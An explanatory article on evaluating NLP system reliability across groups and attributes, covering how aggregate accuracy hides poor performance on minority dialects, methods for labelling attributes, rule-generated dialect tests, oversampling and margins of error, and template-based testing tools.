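# Worst-case and per-attribute evaluation of NLP model reliability

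## Average scores, attributes and reliability

A natural language processing (NLP) system is software that takes text or transcribed speech and returns a label or more text. Examples include chatbots and filters that mark online comments as abusive or harmless. Developers and buyers usually judge such systems by a single number, the share of test examples that the system gets right. However, a small group of users can get very poor service with little effect on this average. Per-attribute evaluation therefore gives a separate score for each dialect, language, spelling habit or other property that varies among the texts the system will process, and it normally reports the lowest of those scores beside the average.

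### The held-out test set

Suppose a company wants a filter for abusive comments. It collects 100,000 comments and pays people to label each one as abusive or harmless. These labels serve as the correct answers. The developers train the filter on 90,000 of the comments and keep the other 10,000 as a held-out test set. They need separate test comments because a system can memorise its training examples, so a high score on those wouldn't show that it can classify new comments.

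Test examples that leak into the training data inflate a model's scores. To prevent this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a testing programme in July in which models run on data that their developers cannot see. The first three tasks use images, but leakage inflates scores on text benchmarks in the same way.

Accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the number of test examples. If the filter gets 9,400 of its 10,000 test comments right, its accuracy is 94%. This is an aggregate score, a single average over all the examples in a test set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the system does on these particular examples, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar examples. The company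 cares about generalized accuracy because its filter has to judge new comments. To estimate it from benchmark accuracy, the company has to assume that the test comments resemble future ones, including in how often each kind appears.

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, observed that people in the field still commonly equated testing with measuring held-out accuracy. The test set is usually drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, so text that is rare in one is about equally rare in the other. The kinds of text the system has had the least chance to learn from therefore have the least effect on its accuracy score.

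### Attributes and groups

An attribute, which Tan and colleagues call a dimension, is a property along which inputs vary in real use. Examples include dialect, language, spelling and the group of people that a comment mentions. Some attributes, mainly dialect, come from the writer. Others come from the text alone, since anybody can write a comment that mentions Muslims.

A group is the set of test examples that share one value of an attribute. For example, all the comments written in Amharic form a group under the attribute "language". Groups consist of examples, not people, although the groups for an attribute like dialect correspond closely to groups of people. Per-attribute scores are scores computed separately for each group of an attribute. Many papers call this disaggregated evaluation.

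Each comment belongs to one group for each attribute. For example, a comment may be in a minority dialect, conventionally spelled and about football. An evaluator can group the same 10,000 comments by dialect, spelling or topic, and each grouping breaks down the same aggregate score differently.

### The aggregate score as a weighted sum

Let the test set hold $N$ examples, of which $n_g$ belong to group $g$, and let the system get $c_g$ of those right. If every example falls into exactly one group, then

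$$A = \frac{\sum_g c_g}{N} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\cdot\frac{c_g}{n_g} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g$$

where $A$ is the aggregate accuracy, $p_g$ is the group's share of the test set and $a_g$ is the accuracy within the group. The same identity holds for any score that is an average over examples, including the losses that developers minimise in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the same picture when they treat the training data as a mixture of groups. Measures that combine several rates, such as F1, do not split up this neatly.

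Of the 10,000 test comments, 96% are in the standard dialect and 4% are in a minority dialect. The first filter gets 95% of the standard-dialect comments right and 70% of the others, so its aggregate accuracy is 0.96 × 95 + 0.04 × 70 = 94.0%. The table also includes a weakened version of that filter that scores much worse on the minority dialect, and a second filter whose accuracy is more even across the two dialects.

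| | Share of test set | First filter | First filter, weakened | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialect | 96% | 95% | 95% | 94.2% |
| Minority dialect | 4% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Aggregate | 100% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 94.0% |

When the minority-dialect score falls from 70% to 50%, which is chance level for a two-way choice, the aggregate falls by 0.8 points. A buyer would probably attribute such a small difference to random variation. The second filter scores 20 points higher than the first on the minority dialect but has the same aggregate, because it scores 0.8 points lower on the 9,600 standard-dialect comments.

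The share $p_g$ limits how much a group's accuracy can change the aggregate. If the first filter got every minority-dialect comment wrong, its aggregate would still be 91.2%. A reader who has only the aggregate can therefore infer little about accuracy on a small group. A score of 94% is consistent with 97.9% on the standard dialect and 0% on the minority dialect, but also with 93.75% and 100%. An aggregate accuracy $A$ guarantees a group more than 0% only when the overall error rate, $1-A$, is smaller than the group's share of the test set. The group's accuracy is then at least $1 - (1-A)/p_g$. With 6% errors and a 4% share, the aggregate guarantees nothing about the minority dialect. It would have to reach 98.8% to guarantee 70% accuracy on that group.

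It can help to count errors instead of successes. The first filter makes 600 mistakes, and 120 of them fall on the minority dialect, which therefore has 20% of the errors but only 4% of the comments. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) measures this imbalance with the Disparity Ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. The paper studies software that inflects Japanese verbs, where accuracy is near 98% but the errors cluster in rare subclasses. For the minority dialect, the ratio is 5 with the first filter and about 1.7 with the second. The group's size cancels out, leaving the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, so a tiny group can show up as clearly as a large one.

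Averaging can also hide failures within a single class. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using recall, the share of a class's true members that a system finds. One subtype makes up 90% of the class and has a recall of 0.95, while the other makes up 10% and has a recall of 0.10. The recall for the whole class is still 0.865. So a developer who reports a filter's results separately for abusive and harmless comments may still overlook a kind of abuse that the filter almost never catches.

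### Where the weights come from

In the identity, $p_g$ is the group's share of the collected data, which need not match its share in real use. If the company sells its filter to a forum where 30% of the comments are in the minority dialect, the group scores stay the same, but the first filter now gets 87.5% of comments right and the second 92.9%. That is a gap of more than five points between two products that had looked identical.

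Rankings on current leaderboards also depend on the mix of prompts. LMArena (since renamed Arena) ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare two answers side by side. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the prompts in one of its datasets concerned programming, and that the rankings changed from one slice of prompts to another. Someone who uses the overall ranking to choose a chatbot for a travel agency is therefore relying partly on votes about programming.

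Aggregate scores from different test sets are comparable only if the sets have the same mix of subgroups. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), which explains Simpson's paradox, describes a hospital with death rates of 60% and 20% in its two subgroups of patients. Its overall rate is 50% rather than the plain average of 40%, which implies that three quarters of the patients belonged to the first subgroup. The mix can also reverse a ranking of filters. A third filter might score 96% on the standard dialect and 75% on the minority dialect, beating the first filter on both. If it were tested on equal numbers of each, its aggregate would be 85.5%, against 94.0% for the first filter.

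One response is to choose the weights deliberately. Maxson and colleagues give smaller subtypes more weight per example. In their illustration, giving the two subtypes equal influence lowers recall from 0.865 to 0.525. Weighting the two dialects equally would put the first filter at 82.5% and the second at 92.1%. These averages separate the filters well, but they no longer estimate how many real comments a filter will get right, and a reader still cannot recover the group scores from them. Maxson and colleagues also caution against assuming that every rare subtype is hard. Some are very easy, and an evaluator can only learn which by scoring the subtypes separately.

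### Reliability

Roughly, the buyer of the filter wants to know whether it will do its job for the people who will use it. Tan and colleagues call this property reliability. Following a 2017 vocabulary from the engineering body IEEE, they define it as the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". "Specified functions" means that the system has a definite job. They therefore exclude raw language models, because it is unclear how to measure their performance, but include a classifier or question-answering service built on such a model.

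Attributes such as dialect enter the definition of reliability through the phrase "specified conditions". Tan and colleagues preferred "reliability" to the more usual "robustness" because NLP researchers tended to describe any text unlike the training data as "noisy". IEEE's definition of robustness similarly concerns how well a system copes with "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". But a person who writes in their own dialect has not submitted an invalid input. If reliability is the standard, the evaluator has to write down which communities the system will serve, and once the minority dialect is on that list, a score of 70% on it means the system has failed at its job. If the standard were robustness, the same score might pass for a decent result on bad data. Tan and colleagues build a testing framework around this idea.

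The word's importance is debatable. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, quotes a later international standard that defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". That wording does not imply that unusual text is defective, so the complaint applies more to a habit of the field than to the term. The two standards nearly agree on reliability. NIST also wants accuracy figures to be accompanied by realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. It only permits breaking results down by segments of the data, which seems weak because a representative test set shows little about a group with a 4% share.

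Research on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps, uses "reliability" more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure it separately from accuracy. To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate $p$ and compute $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always fails a task therefore gets a perfect 1, as does an agent that always succeeds. By that measure, a filter that misjudges the same dialect comments on every run is fully consistent, though Tan and colleagues would call it unreliable for the people who write them. Like Tan and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues object to relying on averages. Average success rates, the usual measure for agents, cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably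 on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

### What a worst case can range over

Once an evaluator has specified the conditions, they can ask how the system performs under the least favourable of them. Papers report this as a "worst-case" figure, but they differ in which cases they compare. Sagawa and colleagues start from a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers subpopulations without a predefined list of groups. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) varies the phrasing of a single request to a chatbot.

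| What varies | What the worst case is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | The lowest score among groups that the evaluator named in advance | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subpopulations not named in advance | The lowest average over any subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the data | Li and colleagues |
| Variants of one input | The score on whichever rewritten version of an example the system handles worst | Tan and colleagues |
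| Wordings of one request | The lowest score among paraphrases with the same meaning and fluency | Cao and colleagues |
| Repeated runs | The worst outcome among several runs of the same task under identical conditions | No source above; Rabanser and colleagues repeat runs but score how far the outcomes agree |

Worst-case scores over groups and over variants can differ even on the same data. The score over groups or subpopulations is the lowest group average, while the score over variants or wordings is the average of each example's lowest score. For example, a filter might be tested on two comments, each in a conventional and an unconventional spelling, and fail on the conventional version of the first and the unconventional version of the second. Each spelling scores 50%, so the worst-group score is 50%. The worst-case score over variants is 0%, because the filter gets one version of each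 comment wrong. When both calculations use the same versions, the score over variants can equal the worst-group score but never exceed it, and adding variants can lower it but never raise it.

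## Choosing attributes and making them testable

To turn a concern such as "the filter may be unfair to Black users" into a score, an evaluator first has to pick a property of the text or its author. They can then sort the test examples by that property, or rewrite them so that only that property changes. Tan and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for this, named DOCTOR after the steps' initials.

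### The six steps of DOCTOR

1. Define the reliability requirements. Experts and advocates for the people affected agree on the attributes to test, the measure of performance and the score that counts as a pass.
2. Operationalise each attribute, which means turning it into a collection of texts that a tester can sample from. For spelling, this could be a list of common misspellings and a rule for inserting them.
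3. Construct the tests, which can be average-case or worst-case.
4. Test the system and report a score for each attribute.
5. Observe the system after release, through complaint forms or "community juries" of affected people.
6. Refine the requirements and the tests in response.

To choose attributes, Tan and colleagues want linguists to propose variations in language, subject experts to propose quirks of the task, and ethicists and social scientists to propose sensitive attributes. They admit that few teams could assemble all these experts for every system, and expect developers with some training in ethics to do the work instead. They also want regulators to hide their tests from developers, who could otherwise tune a system to pass them.

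Their taxonomy of possible attributes has three branches.

| Branch | Covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic phenomena | Spelling, word forms, vocabulary, meaning, syntax, conversational style | "thru" for "through", "fries" for "chips", mixing two languages in one sentence |
| Sensitive attributes | Gender identity, race, age, religion, sexual orientation, disability, place of origin | Pronouns, names, reclaimed slurs, names of cities |
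| Malicious attacks | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Swapping in synonyms until the output changes |

The examples in the second row are all features of text that reflect a sensitive attribute. This follows from the question Tan and colleagues use to check whether an attribute is testable: "What is the system's performance when exposed to variation along dimension d?" If *d* is "gender", the question has no clear answer, because a tester can't tell what to vary. Tan and colleagues suggest "gender pronouns" instead, since a tester can change "he" to "she" in a thousand comments and run the filter again.

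A test this precise can miss other failures related to the same attribute. A filter could pass the pronoun test and still misjudge comments that contain women's names, or comments by women. An evaluator who runs only the pronoun test should therefore report a result about pronouns rather than gender as a whole.

### When the output should change

The evaluator also has to decide what a good system would do when the attribute varies. Tan and colleagues consider a scenario where Singapore's education ministry sets requirements for software that scores essays and short answers. Schools there teach most subjects in English, but many students speak something else at home, and fluency in the prestigious variety of English correlates with social class. A wrongly low mark could keep a student out of their chosen course.

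Suppose one student writes "The merchants brought many spices to Malacca" in a history exam and another writes "The merchant bring many spice to Malacca". Scoring software should give both the same mark for content. Tan and colleagues say that a content mark should also ignore the answer's length, simple vocabulary, misspellings of ordinary words, sentence patterns carried over from a first language and clues to the student's background. It should still respond to answers written to game the scorer. A grammar mark should be lower for the second sentence, but it should also ignore length and spelling. The same pair of sentences can therefore test both marks, with opposite conditions for passing.

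Someone also has to define grammatical error. Tan and colleagues take the standard from whichever variety of English the exam requires. If that is the prestige variety, a student loses marks for constructions that are correct in colloquial Singapore English. The ministry has to defend its choice of variety on educational grounds, since testing the software cannot determine which variety the exam should require.

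In their other scenario, a US social media company wants to detect violent posts. Its system should ignore dialect, spelling, idioms and the mixing of languages. But when a post contains a reclaimed slur, the system should leave it alone if the writer belongs to the group in question, and flag it if an outsider uses the word against them. Two identically worded posts could therefore need opposite labels, so a system that reads only the text must get one of them wrong. The evaluator would also need to know something about each writer to label the posts correctly.

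### Four ways of labelling an attribute

To score groups separately, the evaluator needs a label for every example, and wrong labels tend to make a badly served group look better off. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of comments labelled "minority dialect" that really are in it, and $\pi_0$ the share of comments labelled "standard" that really are standard. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the filter's own errors, then

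$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (\pi_1 + \pi_0 - 1)$$

In the earlier example, the first filter scored 95% on 9,600 standard comments and 70% on 400 minority-dialect ones. Suppose a dialect detector catches 90% of the minority-dialect comments but also flags 5% of the standard ones. It then labels 840 comments as minority dialect, but only 360 of them actually are. The filter appears to score 84.3% on the minority dialect, and the gap appears to be 10.6 points instead of 25.

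**Self-report.** *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian et al., 2024) argues that only people themselves can say what their identity is, so nobody can measure another method's errors without asking them. But it is hard to get enough answers. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He et al., 2026) reports that LinkedIn's voluntary survey covers about 6% of US members, who may not resemble the rest. The team tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but could not determine its size.

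Companies may also stop asking users about an attribute. The job site Jobindex dropped its question about gender in 2021 so that recruiters would not take gender into account. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which studies gender bias in recruiting on the site, therefore had to guess the missing genders from first names.

**Annotation.** An annotator records how a person or text comes across, which may differ from how the person identifies. Gautam and colleagues found that some studies treated annotators' impressions as the truth when testing software that infers gender. Impressions are the right label for other questions, such as whether a system reacts to how a name sounds.

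Dialect labels often come from very few people. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). One trained linguist marked five grammatical features in them. No second annotator checked the labels, and no AAE speaker took part in the annotation.

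**Inference from names and places.** LinkedIn uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines US census tables of surnames and of neighbourhoods. For race $r$, surname $s$ and location $g$,

$$\Pr(r \mid s,g) \propto \Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)$$

The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is probably false.

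*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) checked several such tools against the self-reported race of about 20,000 voters in North Carolina. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those. An older tool trained on voter files, pyethnicity, did slightly better on the same voters and also labelled everyone else. Every tool's labels understated the gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%. Missing labels can also lead to overstated gaps. Haiku left a disproportionate number of older Black voters unlabelled, and its labels overstated a true age gap of 4.3 years by 6.0 years.

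LinkedIn counts each member fractionally towards every racial group, in proportion to the BISG probabilities, rather than assigning a single race. Osoba and colleagues argue that this handles uncertain cases correctly. But in the voter data, weighting by probabilities understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%, which is worse than using single labels. BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together, came within three points of the true 53-point gap. If LinkedIn's scores shrink similarly, its finding of no significant racial difference in one recommendation system is only weak reassurance.

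**Properties computed from the text.** Software can label every example with little effort, but it groups texts by their features, not by who produced them. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) notes that the labels in TwitterAAE, a widely used collection of tweets, show that a tweet contains elements of AAE, not that a native speaker wrote it. Feature-based labels also often miss texts by the speakers of interest. Of the 100 interview excerpts that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, 37 contained none of the five features, so a detector looking for those features would miss more than a third of the excerpts even if it worked perfectly.

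Real detectors make mistakes. The best model in that study reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms, of 0.91. GPT-4.1 mini, with its first set of instructions, had an average precision of 0.51, meaning that about half of its detections were wrong. High accuracy can hide poor detection when a feature is rare. Dunlap and McCoy report 99% accuracy for their detector of "habitual *be*" (as in "he be working"), but they found the construction in only about 30 of every 10,000 interview sentences, so a detector that never found it would be about 99.7% accurate on those interviews.

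The ranking of these methods depends on the evaluator's purpose. A speaker of African American English who writes to a chatbot in standard English belongs in the group if the evaluator is studying how well the chatbot serves people, but not if they are studying how it handles dialect.

### Whether rule-generated dialect can stand in for real speakers

An evaluator can avoid labelling people by rewriting standard text into a dialect. *VALUE* (2022) does this for African American English (AAE) with rules for grammar and vocabulary, and *Multi-VALUE* (2022) extends the method to many varieties of English. Native speakers judged whether the altered sentences were plausible. Every rule scored above 81%, and 55 rules scored 100%. However, the panel had 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one of urban AAE. Even when each rule is plausible, a whole passage may not read like something a speaker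 would write.

*VALUE* warns that synthetic text misses social nuance, including how speakers use more or fewer dialect features depending on the situation, so it applies as many changes as possible as a stress test. Tan and colleagues, whose own tests rely on generated variants, doubted that anyone could guarantee that every generated example would match real AAE.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, compared the two kinds of text directly. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The rewrites lowered the average share of problems solved across the models tested from 59.7% to 52.9%. The researchers then stress-tested five of the models by applying the *Multi-VALUE* rules to the same standard problems at increasing density. Scores generally fell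 as the density rose, but even at the maximum the drop was far smaller than with the human rewrites. The one exception was Phi-3-Mini, a small model. One reason the rules had less effect is that speakers changed whole phrases, such as "encode the answer" to "wrap it up", which the grammar rules don't do.

Newer models have not closed the gap on these problems. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found it in a set of models that included GPT-5.5. Yang also used a model to score how similar two texts are in meaning. Rule-generated dialect scored above 0.98 against its standard original, while real AAE tweets scored 0.92 against human translations into standard English. The figures come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that rule-generated dialect stays too close to the original.

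The human rewrites change more than dialect. Lin and colleagues let the writers add fillers. In one published sample, the rewrite of a programming problem adds remarks explaining why each output is correct, and a mathematics sample contains the typing error "tehn". Some of the drop in performance may come from length, informality or mistakes. The researchers tested typing errors separately and found that, on larger models, these errors hurt performance less than AAE did when both made the text equally hard to predict. They did not test the effect of the added remarks separately.

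Other work supports some uses of synthetic data. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark of artificial speech in over 100 languages and dialects, found a correlation of 0.83 between models' scores on its synthetic recordings and on real ones. That supports using synthetic speech to rank models, but not to estimate how well a model serves real speakers, because the correlation would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower on real speech. For German, Italian and Arabic, *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that artificial spelling changes broadly reproduce how dialect text splits into tokens, the chunks in which a language model reads. This evidence concerns spelling and doesn't address the missing phrases in AAE.

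Asking a language model to write the dialect is riskier. In Dunlap and McCoy's comparison, human interviews had about 515 AAE-type double negatives per 10,000 sentences, while GPT-4o mini's imitations had 23. Llama 3 used "ain't" nearly twice as often as the humans did, and GPT-4o mini hardly used it. The generated interviews also focused heavily on absent fathers, gangs and poverty, so testing a filter on them would change the topic as well as the dialect.

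A test can also be circular if it is built from the same rules as the training data. Han (2026) measured this effect for Korean dialects in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*. Han trained a model on rule-generated dialect and scored how dialectal its output was by counting words from a list, all of which the rules could produce. By this measure, synthetic training data gave 91.8% of the improvement that real data gave. When Han withheld a fifth of the dialect markers from the rules and scored the model on those markers alone, the figure fell to 8.1%. Three measures that did not use the list showed no fall. A developer who trains on published dialect rules could likewise do well on a test built from those rules without serving speakers any better.

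Given these results, rule-generated dialect is more useful for finding faults than for showing that a system is reliable. A filter that fails on a few altered verbs has a problem, but even if it passes, the evaluator still needs to test it on text from real speakers.

### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose that all 400 minority-dialect comments also use unconventional spelling, and that none of the standard ones do. The filter's 70% could then be due to the dialect, the spelling or both. Reweighting the comments can't help, because two of the four combinations of dialect and spelling contain no comments. Tan and colleagues raise the same problem with test sets collected from new sources, which usually differ from the old ones in several ways at once. Building a separate set for each combination quickly becomes impractical, as ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations.

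Names are well known to signal more than race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a test of AI résumé screening, used 18 names to signal Black, Hispanic and white applicants. It acknowledges that names also suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated. If a screener marks down one set of names, the test alone can't show that race was the reason.

An evaluator can fill the empty combinations by editing existing comments, for example by standardising the spelling in the dialect comments. Edited comments raise the same doubts as other synthetic text, and separating the attributes sometimes makes little sense. A spelling such as "gon'" is part of how people write the dialect, and standardising it may produce comments that nobody would post.

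How much this matters depends on the decision. A buyer who wants to know whether dialect speakers get adequate service can use the 70% figure as it is, since those speakers get 70% whatever the cause. A developer who wants to fix the filter needs to know the cause to choose between adding a spelling corrector and collecting more dialect text for training.

### Who decides which attributes count

No team can test everything in the taxonomy. Tan and colleagues think that experts can identify candidate attributes fairly easily, but they call ranking them "a question of values and power". They recommend adopting a code of ethics and including everyone affected in the discussion. This leaves much open, as their scenarios show. In Singapore, a ministry writes the requirements, and student unions or focus groups represent the students. In the social media case, a compliance officer at the company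 that builds the system is responsible for preventing discrimination. The framework lets the people affected give their views but not block a release.

Choosing an attribute also requires choosing its possible values. Jobindex offered only "male" and "female". Gautam and colleagues point out that software for inferring gender usually excludes non-binary people by design, so its error rate for them is almost always 100%. BISG uses six racial categories because the US government does.

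Small samples can also force evaluators to merge groups. For one test of a ranking system, Osoba and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, because the test compares neighbours in a ranked list and some pairings would have been too rare to measure. The merged test found little bias, but it could have given the same result if the system had ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high.

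## Oversampling examples that carry an attribute

A random sample contains few examples of any rare group. If an evaluator draws 1,000 comments from a site where 4% are in a minority dialect, about 40 will be in that dialect. A filter might get 28 of those 40 right, or 70%, but it could easily score 60% or 80% on another 40. Evaluators therefore oversample the group, making it a larger share of the test set than it is of real use, and correct for this when they calculate an overall average.

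### How many examples a group needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error describes how far a score on the sample typically lies from the score on the whole pool. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of examples. In about 95% of samples, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For 40 comments at 70%, that is 14 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. With 500 such comments, the margin is 4 points.

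Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many examples. To get 500 minority-dialect comments by random drawing, an evaluator would have to go through about 12,500 comments, or half a million for a group with a 0.1% share. Groups on which the model is less accurate also need more examples. At 70% accuracy $a(1-a)$ is 0.21, against 0.0475 at 95%, so the same margin takes more than four times as many comments. Evaluation is therefore least accurate for the groups on which models are least reliable, as van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues noted in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023).

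Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, measured this instability in 16 African languages. They tested two models on judging how the meanings of two sentences relate, using random subsets of 50 to 500 examples per language. Accuracy varied most across subsets of 50 to 100 examples and stabilized at around 300, which they recommend as a minimum. That seems a little low, because at 300 examples the formula still gives a margin of nearly 6 points for a system that is right half the time, and large subsets of one test set share many examples, so they agree more than independent samples would. Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small subsets overstate the models' accuracy, which doesn't follow because a random subset has the same expected accuracy as the full set.

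The formula has two weaknesses that matter for small groups. First, it is unreliable when measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the filter got all 40 comments right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though a filter with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 40 right about one time in 18. Second, the formula assumes that the examples are independent. Miller discusses DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. Allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is roughly what a ninth as many independent questions would give. For the same reason, an evaluator learns less from 500 dialect comments by 20 writers than from 500 by 500 writers.

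### Dividing the test set between groups

Suppose the evaluator can label 1,000 comments and can find enough in each dialect. Proportional allocation divides the comments between the groups by their shares of real use, as a random draw does on average, while equal allocation takes the same number from each group. The table shows the resulting margins of error for the first filter, in points above or below the score. The last column gives the margin for the expected score in use, which weights the two groups by their real shares.

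| Allocation | Standard / minority comments | Standard dialect | Minority dialect | Expected score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | about 960 / 40 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| In between | 750 / 250 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Equal allocation is the standard choice when the scores for every group should be about equally precise. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it to check an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The researchers sampled 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's grades. They caution that the resulting figures describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not its average agreement over the raw output.

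The dialect test needs the same caution. With 500 comments in each dialect, the first filter's raw mean is the equally weighted 82.5%, not its expected score in use. To recover the expected score, the evaluator weights each group's accuracy by its real share $p_g$:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_g p_g\,\hat{a}_g, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{A}) = \sqrt{\sum_g p_g^2\,\frac{\hat{a}_g(1-\hat{a}_g)}{n_g}}$$

This restores the 94.0%. The margin is 1.8 points instead of 1.5, because 96% of the weight now rests on 500 standard-dialect comments rather than 960. With the 750/250 split, the average is almost as precise as in the random draw, and the minority-dialect margin is still below 6 points. That split seems better for a company that needs both numbers.

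The evaluator could instead choose the split that makes the average as precise as possible. Each group then gets examples in proportion to $p_g\sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)}$, which here means about 81 minority-dialect comments. This reduces the margin on the average only slightly, from 1.44 points with exactly 40 such comments to 1.41. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also found only modest gains from this method when estimating the mean score of a large collection of student essays. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the most variable groups were too small to affect the average much.

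Oversampling helps more when the measure depends on rare cases. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that, at a strict setting, would label only 7% of paragraphs as about wages. In a simulation with 1,000 repetitions, the developers drew 60 examples from each of ten strata, reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling, and compared them with random samples. The variance of the recall estimate was just over a third of that from random sampling. They also averaged F1 across the strata, although overall F1 is not generally an average of the strata's F1 scores. It would be safer to weight the counts of hits, misses and false alarms, then compute F1 from the totals.

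The evaluator needs a source other than the oversampled set for each dialect's real share of comments. One cheap source is a random sample that annotators label only for dialect. Once the evaluator has precise group scores, they can reuse them for other customers. For the forum where 30% of comments are in the minority dialect, the 500/500 test gives a predicted accuracy of 87.5%, to within 1.8 points, compared with 4.4 points for the random draw of 1,000 comments.

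### Searching existing data

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) calls any collection of examples chosen for evaluation a slice. The toolkit, an early attempt to bring scattered testing methods together, builds slices in four ways: selecting a subpopulation of a dataset, transforming existing examples, attacking the system with deliberately harmful changes, or importing a separate test set. Selecting a subpopulation takes the least computing power because the evaluator can reuse predictions the system has already made on existing examples.

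Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit in a three-hour remote session with one member of the team behind Salesforce's sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. One of the researchers ran the experiments, which tested 172 subpopulations and found 12 where performance fell significantly, by up to 18%. The Salesforce team had mainly worried about bias, but performance fell on certain topics and not on slices built around nine identity-related words. It also fell by 6% on simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on an outside dataset.

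A search across 172 slices will raise false alarms. If "significantly" meant the usual 5% level, chance alone would make eight or nine slices look bad. A team should retest the suspicious slices on new examples before trying to fix them.

Slicing a labelled test set can't add examples to a small group, so the evaluator has to search unlabelled text, usually with keywords or a detector. With the dialect detector from the earlier example, three in seven flagged comments are in the dialect, so a person would have to check about 1,170 flagged comments to find 500 in the dialect, instead of 12,500 random ones. However, the comments that the detector misses are probably those with the fewest dialect features, so the score mostly measures performance on strongly marked dialect.

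*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a project that labels expressions of grievance, draws one random sample, one sample of sentences that score high on a keyword list, and one of sentences that score low. It uses the high-scoring sentences to measure how often the keywords flag sentences that express no grievance, and the low-scoring ones to find grievances the keywords miss. For claims about the whole population, it uses only the random sample or a sample weighted back to a stated population.

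### Commissioning new text

An evaluator can also pay people to write examples that carry the attribute. Tan and colleagues cite a cost of $60,000 for the 96,000 question-and-answer pairs in DROP, or about 63 cents each. They regard human-made test sets as the gold standard, but think writing new ones for every system is infeasible. The price also depends on who can do the writing. For their AAE rewrites, Lin and colleagues needed speakers of the dialect who could also follow programming and logic problems.

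Crowdworkers who want to maximise their hourly pay may reuse the same few patterns, as Gill, Ravichander and Marasović observed in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025). This creates the clustering problem again, because the evaluator has many examples but few independent ones.

### Writing templates

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Software fills the slots from word lists and produces every combination, including "I didn't love the food". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built the best-known tool of this kind, CheckList. Its users work through a grid. The rows are capabilities such as vocabulary, negation, named entities and fairness, and the columns are three types of test:

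- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, for instance short sentences that contain a negation.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and the system fails if its output changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

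Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text, because they only compare the system's outputs before and after the change.
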